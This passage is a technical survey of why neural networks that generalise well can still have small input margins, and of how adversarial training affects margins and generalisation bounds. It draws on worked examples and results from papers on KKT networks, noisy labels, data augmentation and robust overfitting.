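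$$k\left(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\right)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$.

With a training set of at least $k\ln^2d$ examples, and with high probability, three things hold for large enough $d$:

- Every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions has a test error close to zero, whatever its width.
- For each of these networks, one fixed change of length at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, added or subtracted according to the label, flips the prediction on nearly all new examples. Here $c$ is the share of clusters in the rarer class.
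- Some other two-layer network also classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but fooling it takes a change longer than $\sqrt d/8$.

The first statement also covers the network with the largest normalised margin, so even that network can be fooled by small changes. The weakness therefore does not come from gradient flow stopping at a solution with a smaller margin, as it does in the earlier examples.

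Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparison with a linear classifier. Adding up the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, gives a linear classifier that is right on almost all new examples. However, its score changes when an input moves towards or away from any of the $k$ centres, so an attacker can combine $k$ small movements into one change. The KKT networks are not linear, but they are also sensitive to all the clusters at once. The robust network has one unit per cluster, each with a threshold, and near any example its output depends only on that example's cluster. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also accurate and robust on the same data.

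The setting is highly idealised. For inputs with 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, with perpendicular centres and $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, the condition allows at most nine clusters, and about 580 training examples are enough. A hundred clusters need about 44,000 dimensions. The robust network's advantage grows only like $\sqrt k$, with an unspecified constant, so the theorem guarantees little when there are few clusters. Still, it proves that a network can generalise well and have the largest possible normalised margin while having a very poor input margin.

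### Before the limit

The KKT conditions describe a limit that real training never reaches, so the fragility might appear only after unrealistically long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rules this out for similar data with exactly perpendicular clusters. It analyses gradient descent step by step from small random weights, with only the first layer trained, and shows that within a finite time each hidden unit's weights come close to an average of cluster centres. The resulting network can be fooled by changes of the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$, while the most robust network possible would withstand changes of the order of $\sqrt d$.

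They also found that more detailed labels remove the problem in this setting. If the training labels name the cluster instead of only the class, a two-layer network learns the clusters separately, and the two-class predictor built from it has the best possible order of robustness. With only class labels, gradient descent can average over clusters that the detailed labels force it to distinguish, even though the inputs are the same.

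Maximising the margin doesn't always conflict with having a large input margin. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU units that learns to separate the points −1 and +1 on a line. The only KKT direction puts the boundary at 0, where the input margin has its largest possible value of 1. But for almost every initialisation, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only at the rate $1/\ln t$, as slowly as for linear classifiers. The paper also cites a result by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data when the network uses powers of the ReLU. Whether the two goals conflict therefore depends on the data and the activation function.

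### The smallest margin and the average margin

Even when training increases an input margin, that margin may not be the one that matters for robustness. The theory for linear classifiers concerns the smallest margin in the training set, but the robust error for changes of a given size depends on how many inputs lie within that distance of the boundary.

Suppose 99 label-adjusted points lie at $(2,0)$ and one lies at $(0,\,0.5)$. A classifier whose weight vector is at an angle of 0.1 radians to the first axis puts the 99 points 1.99 from the boundary and the last point 0.05 from it. The largest-margin classifier puts all 100 points 0.485 from its boundary. Its smallest margin is almost ten times larger than the first classifier's, but its average margin is 0.485 instead of 1.97. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 could fool the first classifier on one point in a hundred and the second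 on every point.

Wu and Yu observed this pattern on real images in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, which it can do without training errors. The smallest margin rose towards that of the support vector machine, while the average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling. They report the same trend for linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer and convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

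The evidence is strongest for the linear classifiers, whose distances are exact. For the other networks, Wu and Yu estimated distances from the steepest gradient among about 51,000 random points around each image, and these estimates do not fit their attack results well. An ordinary convolutional network on MNIST had an estimated average margin of 1.01, yet their attack failed to fool it on 87.5% of the images with changes of length 2. If those images were that robust, the average margin would be at least about 1.7. Either the estimate is too low or the attack missed changes that work. Wu and Yu also acknowledge that the two margins may not conflict on some data sets, such as highly symmetric ones.

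### Fitting wrong labels

The examples so far had correct labels. Wrong labels can cause small input margins more directly, because a network with zero training error gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled training point, and correctly labelled examples may lie close to those points.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turn this into a theorem that holds for every classifier, whatever its form. Suppose that balls of radius $\rho$, each containing inputs of only one class, cover all the data, and that there are $N$ balls with equal probability. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the training set has at least

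$$\frac N\eta\,\ln\frac N\delta$$

examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every ball contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so a change of length $2\rho$ is enough to fool any classifier that fits all the labels, on every input. With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and $\delta=0.01$, this takes about 92,000 examples. The test error can still be zero, since the classifier may be wrong at the mislabelled points and nowhere else.

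How serious this is depends on the size of the balls. If the data are so spread out that covering them takes large balls, a change of $2\rho$ is large. If covering them takes many small balls, the required training set becomes enormous.

Sanyal and colleagues generated data by adding noise to one image of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, then flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted all of them. At the highest noise level, the test error stayed very close to zero across a range of proportions of flipped labels, while the error under attack rose sharply. When they plotted the network's internal representations, most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training points. Early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, it had far fewer adversarial examples. Stopping early therefore helped for much the same reason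 as in the linear analysis of noisy labels, where fitting every label raised the test error.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain some wrong labels too. But Sanyal and colleagues stress that wrong labels are not the only cause of adversarial examples, and that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than this mechanism alone would explain. They also construct data with no label noise for which every linear classifier that fits the training set is vulnerable, but a classifier of a different form is accurate and robust.

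### How far apart real classes lie

If images of different classes were nearly identical, no classifier could have large input margins, and none of this would matter much in practice. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class in four data sets. They used the maximum norm, the largest change in any one pixel value, instead of the Euclidean norm of the theorems above. The last column gives half the smallest distance, which is the farthest a boundary can be from both images in the closest pair.

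| Data set | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In every case the room is larger than the usual attack size, 1.5 times as large for SVHN and 18 times as large for Restricted ImageNet. These figures exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in these two sets. Distances between test images and training images of other classes are slightly larger.

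Yang and colleagues also prove that if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after a change of length up to $r$. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An unchanged input is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. After a change of length up to $r$, it is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from any other, so its own class is still the nearest or tied for nearest.

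Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, so the proof doesn't show how to learn it from a finite training set. The measurements cover only the images in the collections, and other images may include closer pairs. Still, the measurements make it unlikely that crowded classes are the main reason small changes fool networks on these data sets. As with the perpendicular inputs, there is room for a much better boundary than ordinary training finds.

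### The margin that generalisation needs

Small input margins are consistent with the 2017 theorem and the earlier classical bounds. Suppose the 100 perpendicular inputs are the entire population, so every new example is one of them with its usual label. The linear classifier that sums the labelled inputs has a geometric margin of 0.1. The bound in Sutherland's notes, $4R/(\rho\sqrt n)$, guarantees a test error of at most 10% with 160,000 training examples and at most 1% with 16 million. An attacker can still fool this classifier on every input with a change slightly longer than 0.1. The altered inputs are not in the population, so they don't affect the test error.

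The margin only has to be large compared with $R/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as the training set grows, to guarantee good generalisation. To guarantee robustness, it has to exceed the largest change an attacker can make, which does not depend on $n$. With enough data, a margin can therefore be large enough to guarantee a low test error but far too small to stop an attack. This is true even of linear classifiers, for which the remark in the 2017 paper is exactly right once one divides the output margin by the length of the weight vector.

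In deep networks, the theorem's margin is a difference between output scores, not a distance between inputs. Dividing it by a suitable Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which no change to the input can change the predicted label. But the three networks in the first table show that a network with a larger guaranteed distance can have a smaller actual distance to the nearest input it labels differently.

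## What adding adversarial examples does to the margin

The most common defence against adversarial examples is to add them to the training set with their original labels and retrain the network. Before retraining, the network misclassifies every added example, so each has a negative margin. After retraining to zero error, every output margin is positive, though the added examples tend to lie closer to the boundary than the originals. The original examples may also have larger input margins than before.

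### Before retraining

Suppose a network has zero training error on $n$ examples and an attack finds one adversarial example for each of them. The network misclassifies all $n$ new points, so its error on the enlarged set of $2n$ points is ½. The new points' output margins are negative, or zero for a tie, which Bartlett and colleagues count as an error in their proof. The margin term of the 2017 bound is the fraction of points with an output margin of at most $\gamma$, so on the enlarged set it is at least ½ for every threshold $\gamma$. With nine adversarial examples per training example, it would be at least 0.9.

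For the 100 perpendicular inputs, the linear classifier that sums the labelled inputs has a weight vector of length 10 and gives each input an output margin of 1. Moving an input by 0.4 straight towards the boundary lowers its output margin by 0.4 × 10 = 4, to −3.

Guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of ½, so an upper limit of ½ or more on the error is uninformative. But the theorem doesn't apply to the enlarged set, because it requires independent draws from a distribution that does not depend on the sample. The attacker computes each adversarial example from a training example and the trained network, which depends on all the other training examples.

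The network has the same weights and the same margins on the original $n$ examples as before the attack, so the theorem gives the same upper limit on its test error.

The theorem does cover altered inputs in one case. If the attack is aimed at a different network, trained on separate data, then the altered examples, taken without the originals, are independent draws from a new distribution. The theorem then bounds the error on new inputs altered in the same way, but not on inputs altered to attack the network itself.

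To cover such attacks, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, keep the original sample and change the loss. Their adversarial margin loss is the share of examples that have an output margin of at most $\gamma$ after an attack on the network in question. The examples are still independent draws, but each predictor is now a network combined with its own attack, and such combinations are more complex than the networks alone. For an attack that takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the loss, the main part of the complexity term in the PAC-Bayes bound grows by a factor of

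$$1+\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\,P\,\sum_{i=1}^{L}\;\prod_{j\le i}\|A_j\|_\sigma ,$$

where $P$ is the product of all the spectral norms and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the length of the loss gradient near the data. In the earlier worked example of five layers with spectral norm 2, taking $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$ gives a factor of about 199. If all the spectral norms were 1, it would be 1.5, which is why Farnia and colleagues recommend limiting these norms during adversarial training.

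The proof needs smooth activation functions, so it excludes the ReLU. It also assumes a lower limit $\kappa$ on the size of the loss gradient, which may not hold because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanishes on examples with large output margins. Farnia and colleagues report that the assumption held in their image experiments. Even so, a larger upper limit doesn't prove that resisting attacks takes more data.

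### Retraining the small example

No linear classifier can fit both the 100 perpendicular inputs and the 100 adversarial examples. The average positive input and the average negative input are 0.2 apart. The attack moves every positive input by 0.4 in one direction and every negative input by 0.4 in the opposite direction, so the two averages pass each other and end up 0.6 apart. A linear classifier that gets all the original inputs right gives the positive average a higher score than the negative average. After the attack, it gives the positive average the lower score, so it must misclassify at least one adversarial example.

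The network with thresholds can fit all 200 points. In a version scaled down by half, unit $i$ outputs $x_i-\tfrac12$ when coordinate $i$ exceeds ½ and zero otherwise, and the output weights are the labels. A change of length 0.4 leaves coordinate $i$ of input $i$ at 0.6 or more and every other coordinate at 0.4 or less, so only unit $i$ is active. The output margin is therefore at least 0.1, and it equals 0.1 when the change lowers coordinate $i$ to 0.6.

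| | Linear classifier | Network with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Input margin, original inputs | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Input margin, worst changes of size 0.4 | misclassified | 0.1 |
| Output margin, original inputs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output margin, worst changes of size 0.4 | −3 | 0.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 10 | 10 |
| Output margin ÷ product, original inputs | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Output margin ÷ product, worst changes | −0.3 | 0.01 |

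Replacing the linear classifier with this network makes the input margin of the original inputs five times as large but halves their normalised margin. The product of spectral norms in the table leaves out the thresholds. Treating them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1 raises the product to about 51 and lowers the normalised margins further.

Lyu and Li suggest enlarging the normalised margin to make networks more robust, but here the input margin grows while the normalised margin shrinks.

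The added points are not always close to the new boundary. The attack on the linear classifier spreads its change over all 100 coordinates, so it lowers coordinate $i$ of a positive or negative input by only 0.04 and leaves the point 0.46 from the new network's boundary. To get points only 0.1 from the boundary, an attacker has to compute a new attack against the new network. Adversarial training recomputes the worst changes for the current network at every step.

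If a network correctly classifies every point within a distance $e$ of a training example, the example's input margin $r$ is at least $e$. Correctly classifying only the training examples themselves does not guarantee this. The worst change of length $e$ moves the example straight towards the nearest point on the decision boundary, which reduces its distance from the boundary to $r-e$.

### Linear classifiers and small changes

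For linear classifiers, one can work out the worst change exactly. A change of length at most $e$ does the most damage when it points straight towards the boundary, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le e}\;y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,(w\cdot x)-e\,\|w\| .$$

Dividing by $\|w\|$ shows that the attack lowers every geometric margin by $e$. If the largest possible geometric margin on the original data is $g$ and $e$ is smaller than $g$, the largest possible on the worst altered data is $g-e$. The same classifier achieves both, because subtracting the same number from every classifier's margin doesn't change which margin is largest.

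Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, use this to show that the largest-margin classifier also fits all the adversarial examples from earlier rounds, with a margin of at least $g-e$. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on the worst altered examples converges in direction to that classifier, as ordinary gradient descent does. Adversarial training with small changes therefore affects only how fast a linear classifier converges to that direction.

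A variant of the perceptron shows how this works. Charles and colleagues make it correct its weights not only after a mistake but also whenever some change of size $e$ would cause one. If no input is longer than 1, each correction adds at least $g-e$ to the component of $w$ along the best direction and at most $(1+e)^2$ to the squared length of $w$. After $T$ corrections, $T(g-e)$ is therefore at most $\sqrt T\,(1+e)$, which gives

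$$T\le\left(\frac{1+e}{g-e}\right)^2 .$$

When the corrections stop, the margin is at least $e$. For the 100 perpendicular inputs, where $g=0.1$, reaching a margin of 0.05 takes at most 441 corrections, and reaching 0.09 takes at most 11,881. The ordinary perceptron stops after at most 100 corrections, but its margin could be almost zero.

Charles and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent with adversarial examples and the logistic loss. It needs at most polynomially many steps in $1/(g-e)$ to reach a margin of $e$, whereas ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many. One setting they use has a single label-adjusted point at $(1,0)$, so that $g=1$, and starting weights of $(0,10)$. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the point's second coordinate is zero. To reach a margin of 0.9, it has to raise the first weight to about 20.6, which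 takes about 930 million steps with a step size of 1.

With worst-case changes of size 0.9 and the same step size, training reaches that margin in 13 steps. The term $e\|w\|$ acts like a penalty on large weights, so every step also shrinks the useless second weight. The proof requires a smaller step size, and training would then take a few hundred steps.

Li and colleagues obtain a stronger result by bringing $e$ very close to $g$. The loss on the altered examples then falls only if $(g-e)\|w\|$ grows, so $w$ must become very long. The part of $w$ that points in wrong directions stays bounded, so the direction of $w$ improves. After $T$ steps the error in the direction is of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $1/\ln T$.

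To get this rate, one must fix the number of steps in advance and choose $e$ to suit it, knowing $g$ almost exactly. The abstract of the published version, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, mentions the fixed number of steps, but the preprint's abstract does not. With 50,000 examples and $g=0.1$, the formula for $e$ gives a positive number only if training lasts at least 90 million steps. The bound of Charles and colleagues is more useful in practice because it works for any $e$ below $g$.

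### Changes larger than the margin

When $e$ exceeds $g$, no linear classifier can classify every training example correctly under every change of that size. Li and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss then has a unique minimum at finite weights. The same weights minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of $w$. Because the weights no longer grow forever, the argument that ordinary training leads to the largest margin doesn't apply.

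For the 100 perpendicular inputs, the switch happens abruptly at $e = 0.1$. Just below that value, the exponential loss can still approach zero. Just above it, the best weights are all zero, so the classifier gives every input the same score. When all the examples have the same small margin, a linear classifier can't reduce the loss by fitting some of them worse.

The outcome is better when only a few examples are hard. In the earlier data set, with 99 label-adjusted points at $(2,0)$ and one at $(0,\,0.5)$, the largest-margin classifier puts every point 0.485 from the boundary, so attacks of size 0.5 can fool it on all of them. Minimising the exponential loss under such attacks instead gives weights in the direction $(8,15)$. This classifier puts the 99 points 0.94 from the boundary and the last one 0.44, so the attacks can fool it on only one point in a hundred.

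All the original points are still correctly classified, and their average margin has nearly doubled, but the smallest margin has fallen from 0.485 to 0.44. Someone who looked only at the smallest margin would conclude that adversarial training had done harm.

### Changes measured in other norms

Attacks on images usually limit the largest change to any pixel, not the Euclidean length of the change. If the attack limits the $q$-norm, the worst change lowers the score by $e\|w\|_p$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For the maximum norm, $\|w\|_p$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Li and colleagues show that, as long as some linear classifier withstands the attack, gradient descent converges in direction to the solution of

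$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\Big(y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)-e\,\|w\|_p\Big).$$

The Euclidean norm still appears because it comes from gradient descent, while the $p$-norm comes from the attack. Adversarial training now changes the final classifier. With one label-adjusted point at $(2,1)$ and changes of at most $e$ in the maximum norm, the solution points in the direction $(2-e,\;1-e)$ for $e$ below 1 and $(1,0)$ for $e$ between 1 and 2.

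| Size of the changes in training | Direction of $w$ | Input margin, maximum norm | Input margin, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 | 2.21 |
| 1 or more, but below 2 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training against one kind of change thus enlarges one input margin and shrinks another. In general, the classifier's margin in the attack's norm is at least $e$, and it approaches the largest possible value as $e$ approaches that value. Li and colleagues prove only the slow rate of $\ln n/\ln t$ for these norms. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) extends the point about where the two norms come from, finding that both the optimiser and the architecture affect how robust an adversarially trained classifier is.

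### How many added examples guarantee a margin

These results depend on gradient descent. If retraining may return any classifier that fits the enlarged set, adding adversarial examples can achieve very little. Charles and colleagues show this with two training points in $d$ dimensions, at $\gamma v$ and $-\gamma v$ for a unit vector $v$, with opposite labels. In every round the attacker adds the worst altered versions of both points, and the learner returns a linear classifier that fits everything so far. The margin on the two original points can stay at or below $\epsilon$ for

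$$\frac12\exp\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{(\gamma+\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

rounds, where $c$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is at most the size of the changes. A space with many dimensions contains exponentially many directions that are far apart from one another, and the adversarial examples from one round rule out only boundaries tilted in roughly one of them. The learner can move on to a new direction each time. Zero error on the enlarged set is therefore compatible with an almost zero input margin, round after round.

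In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) work out how many points must be added to a training set to guarantee that every classifier of a given kind that fits the enlarged set has a positive input margin on the original examples.

For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, at least $d+1$ added points are needed to guarantee a positive margin. That many can also force the largest possible margin, but placing them correctly requires already knowing the largest-margin boundary. If each added point must lie within a fixed distance of a training example, some data sets need at least as many added points as training examples. In one such data set, one class lies on a steep parabola. The tangent at any example on the parabola without an added neighbour separates the two classes but passes through that example, so the tangent has zero margin.

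Random changes are far less efficient than worst-case ones. If $N$ added points are training examples plus random changes of length $r$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guaranteed margin is at most

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}} .$$

With 99% probability, a million random changes in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions guarantee a margin of at most 11% of their length. Raising that limit to half their length would take about $10^{165}$ changes. The limit is low because a random direction hardly ever points at the boundary, which is also why the earlier noise test was so mild.

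One can compensate by making the random changes much longer than the largest possible margin $g$, up to roughly $g\sqrt{d/\ln N}$. The enlarged set then remains linearly separable with high probability, and adding on the order of $nd^2$ points is enough to force a margin that is a fixed fraction of $g$. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, this is about $5\times10^{11}$ points, ignoring constants. If the changes are longer still, the two classes mix and no linear classifier fits the enlarged set.

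A sufficiently flexible classifier can fit any finite number of added points and still have zero margin, since it can bend its boundary around each one. Rajput and colleagues therefore limit their analysis of nonlinear classifiers to those they call respectful. If several points with the same label fit into a ball of radius $\epsilon$, a respectful classifier must also give that label to every point between them. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are respectful when $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between the classes.

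For respectful classifiers, it is enough to surround every training example with $d+1$ added points within $\epsilon$ of it. The example then lies inside a small body whose corners all have its label. Some data sets need about this many points. At $d+1$ per training example instead of one, the total is around 10,100 added points for the 100 perpendicular inputs and 154 million for CIFAR-10.

These counts apply to the worst classifier that fits the enlarged data set. Gradient descent doesn't pick the worst one, and on linearly separable data it reaches large margins without any added points. But the counts show that retraining a network to zero error on one adversarial example per training example proves little about its input margins, which have to be measured separately.

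### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li's result on ordinary training of deep networks has a counterpart for adversarial training. *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Lyu and Zhu, 2022) starts with deep linear networks on linearly separable data. The product of the weight matrices converges in direction to the largest-margin classifier for the original data, as a single linear layer does.

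For nonlinear homogeneous networks, Lyu and Zhu show that adversarial training converges in direction to a solution of the KKT conditions of a margin problem in which the margins are measured on adversarial examples instead of the original inputs. So adversarial training, like ordinary training, enlarges an output margin relative to the weights. This solution need not have the largest margin, which is the same caveat that Vardi and colleagues raised about ordinary training.

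The perpendicular inputs show why changing the margin problem can help. The two merged units from the earlier comparison suit ordinary training because their weights are small. But under attacks of size 0.4, they behave like the linear classifier and misclassify the altered inputs, so they can't solve the new problem. Thresholds are now useful despite the extra weight they require.

### Whether the normalised margin has to fall

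Adding points to a training set can lower a given network's smallest margin but never raise it. The largest normalised margin possible on the enlarged set therefore cannot exceed the largest possible on the original set, whichever measure of the weights is used to normalise. If ordinary training had already found the largest normalised margin on the original set, retraining on the enlarged set could not improve on it, even when the margin is measured only on the original examples.

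But ordinary training usually stops far from that maximum. For linear classifiers with $e$ below $g$, adversarial training raises the normalised margin on the original examples, and can do so much faster than ordinary training. This also improves the margin guarantee for unaltered test data. In this setting, once training has resumed, adding adversarial examples destroys neither the input margin nor the normalised margin.

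In the example with thresholds, the normalised margin does fall. Dividing the margin by the product of the spectral norms gives half the linear classifier's value, which doubles the complexity term of the 2017 bound at a threshold just below the smallest margin. Dividing by the full spectral complexity, with zero reference matrices and without the thresholds, makes the normalised margin about 200 times smaller. This is the loss of margin that matters for generalisation, because the guarantee for unaltered data depends on the normalised margins of the original examples. That guarantee doesn't depend on the negative margins before retraining or the narrow margins of the added points afterwards.

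But a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. If the 100 inputs are the entire population, both classifiers have a test error of zero. The robust error is the share of inputs that can be misclassified after a change of a given size. For changes of size 0.4, it is 100% for the linear classifier and zero for the network with thresholds. The network therefore generalises no worse than the linear classifier, although its normalised margin suggests that it should.

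## What measurements of adversarially trained networks show

Real networks may behave differently from the small worked examples. If normalised margins govern generalisation, networks trained on adversarial examples should have smaller normalised margins and wider generalisation gaps than ordinarily trained networks.

The ordinary gap is the test error minus the training error on unaltered images. The 2017 theorem bounds only this gap. The robust gap is the robust error on test images minus the robust error on training images. Computing a large network's robust error exactly is impractical, so researchers run an attack and count how often it succeeds. An attack can miss a change that would cause an error, so the measured robust errors are lower bounds on the true ones.

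### The size of the gaps

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a ResNet that Madry and colleagues trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2018. The network withstood attacks on nearly 100% of the training images but only 47% of the test images. By 2021 other groups had reached about 80% on training images and 60% on test images, which reduced the gap between the two from about 53 points to 20. Most of that 33-point reduction came from a worse fit to the training set, and only 13 points came from better results on test images.

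Xiao and colleagues measured both gaps for VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Their attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. They searched for the most damaging change in 20 small steps during training and 40 during testing. The table gives the errors in per cent.

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
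| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The ordinarily trained network has a robust gap of zero only because it fails on every attacked image. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked test images to 41%. But it also widened the ordinary gap by a factor of 2.5, which the margin explanation predicts, and left a robust gap of almost 59 points. Xiao and colleagues use the term "robust overfitting" for a near-perfect fit to attacked training images combined with poor results on attacked test images.

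### Why resisting attacks takes more data

One possible reason for the robust gap is that learning to resist attacks takes more training examples, even for models much simpler than deep networks. Farnia and colleagues report that Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved lower bounds on the number of examples linear classifiers need to resist attacks on normally distributed data.

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner's weight vector $w$ is the average of the training examples after each is multiplied by its label. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the output margin by up to half the sum of the absolute weights.

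With a single training example, the output margin on a new input is about 10,000, give or take 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But most of $w$ is noise from that one example, and the absolute values of its weights add up to about 40,700. The attack therefore lowers the margin by about 20,300, so the classifier gets nearly every attacked input wrong. The margin on the training example is about 260,000, so the attack fails on it.

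| Training examples | Test error | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 0 | nearly 100% |
| 4 | almost 0 | 0 | about 70% |
| 9 | almost 0 | 0 | about 1% |
| 25 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

Noise in the weights does little harm on an unaltered input, because the noise in that input is almost perpendicular to the noise in the weights. But an attacker can change each coordinate of the input to line up with the noise in the weights. Training on more examples averages out the noise in the weights. If the standard deviation of the noise in the inputs grows like the fourth root of the number of dimensions, one example is still enough for a low test error, but the number needed to resist the attack grows like the square root of the number of dimensions.

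Results on CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. When Xiao and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images, an ordinarily trained VGG-19's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 32% to 62%, while an adversarially trained VGG-19's accuracy on attacked images rose only from 12% to 21%. They caution that even 50,000 images are too few to train these networks well on CIFAR-100.

Yin and colleagues (2019), including Peter Bartlett of the 2017 theorem, studied the same problem with Rademacher complexity. Consider linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions whose weight vectors have length at most $b$, and an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to $e$. As before, the attack lowers every margin by $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is at most $\sqrt d\,b$, so the complexity $\mathfrak R_{\text{adv}}$ of the margins after the attack satisfies

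$$\mathfrak R_{\text{adv}}\le\mathfrak R+\frac{e\,\sqrt d\,b}{2\sqrt n},$$

where $\mathfrak R$ is the complexity without an attack. By the lower bound that Xiao and colleagues take from this line of work, $\mathfrak R_{\text{adv}}$ is also at least as large as each of the two terms on the right.

For images with 3,072 dimensions and $e=8/255$, the extra term is $0.87\,b/\sqrt n$. If pixel values are around ½, images have a length of about 28 and the ordinary term can be as large as $28\,b/\sqrt n$, so the extra term adds only a few per cent.

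The attack affects the margin much more. If the weights are spread evenly over the pixels, it reduces the geometric margin by $e\sqrt d\approx1.74$. A margin of 2 falls to 0.26, which makes the complexity term of a margin bound nearly eight times as large. So for linear classifiers, margins can explain a wide robust gap even if the attack barely changes the complexity of the class.

### A margin bound for deep networks under attack

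Extending this analysis to deep networks took longer because the proof of the 2017 theorem covers one layer at a time and treats the data entering each layer as fixed. This assumption fails under attack, because the most damaging change to an image depends on the whole network.

Xiao and colleagues get round this with what they call intermediate adversarial examples. Suppose the worst attack on an image against network A raises A's loss to 0.9, and the worst attack against network B raises B's loss to 0.6. On the altered image that is worst for A, B's loss is at most 0.6, since no permitted change can raise it further. The two losses therefore differ by at least 0.3 on that image. So if two networks have nearly equal losses on every permitted version of an image, they also have nearly equal losses after their own worst attacks. A cover for the networks then provides a cover for the networks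 under attack.

The cover must work for every altered image at once, so Xiao and colleagues put a grid on all the weights instead of using the sampling argument from 2017. For ReLU networks with $L$ layers and $N$ weights, and changes of Euclidean length at most $e$, their result is

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\,\text{adv}}_\gamma+\frac{96\,(B+e)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{N\ln(3L)}\;\prod_{i=1}^L M_i+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

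Here $\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\,\text{adv}}_\gamma$ is the share of training examples whose output margin is at most $\gamma$ after the worst attack. $B$ is the length of the longest input, and $M_i$ is a limit, fixed in advance, on the Frobenius norm of layer $i$.

This bound is as far from informative as the 2017 one. Suppose a network has five layers of 1,000 units, each layer with spectral norm 2, and is trained on 50,000 inputs of length 1. With a threshold of 10 and changes of length 0.1, the complexity term is about 5,600 even if every Frobenius norm has its smallest possible value, 2. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds exceed $10^9$ for their VGG networks.

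They nevertheless use the bound to explain the gaps in their table. They compare the factors that don't depend on training, which are $(B+e)\,h\sqrt{L\ln L}$ for networks of width $h$ under attack and, in the bound of Golowich and colleagues, $B\sqrt L$ for unaltered data. The factor under attack is larger, so they conclude that part of the robust gap is unavoidable in adversarial training.

This comparison doesn't support the conclusion. In the example above, the factor is about 1,400 times as large under attack, but the attack contributes only a factor of 1.1. The other factor of about 1,270 comes from the grid on the weights and would remain if $e$ were zero. Xiao and colleagues' lower bound on the complexity contains $B+e$ and the product of the norms but no factor for width. Resisting attacks may well be inherently harder, as the linear example suggests, but the difference between these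 two upper bounds comes mostly from how they were proved.

### Margins and weights after adversarial training

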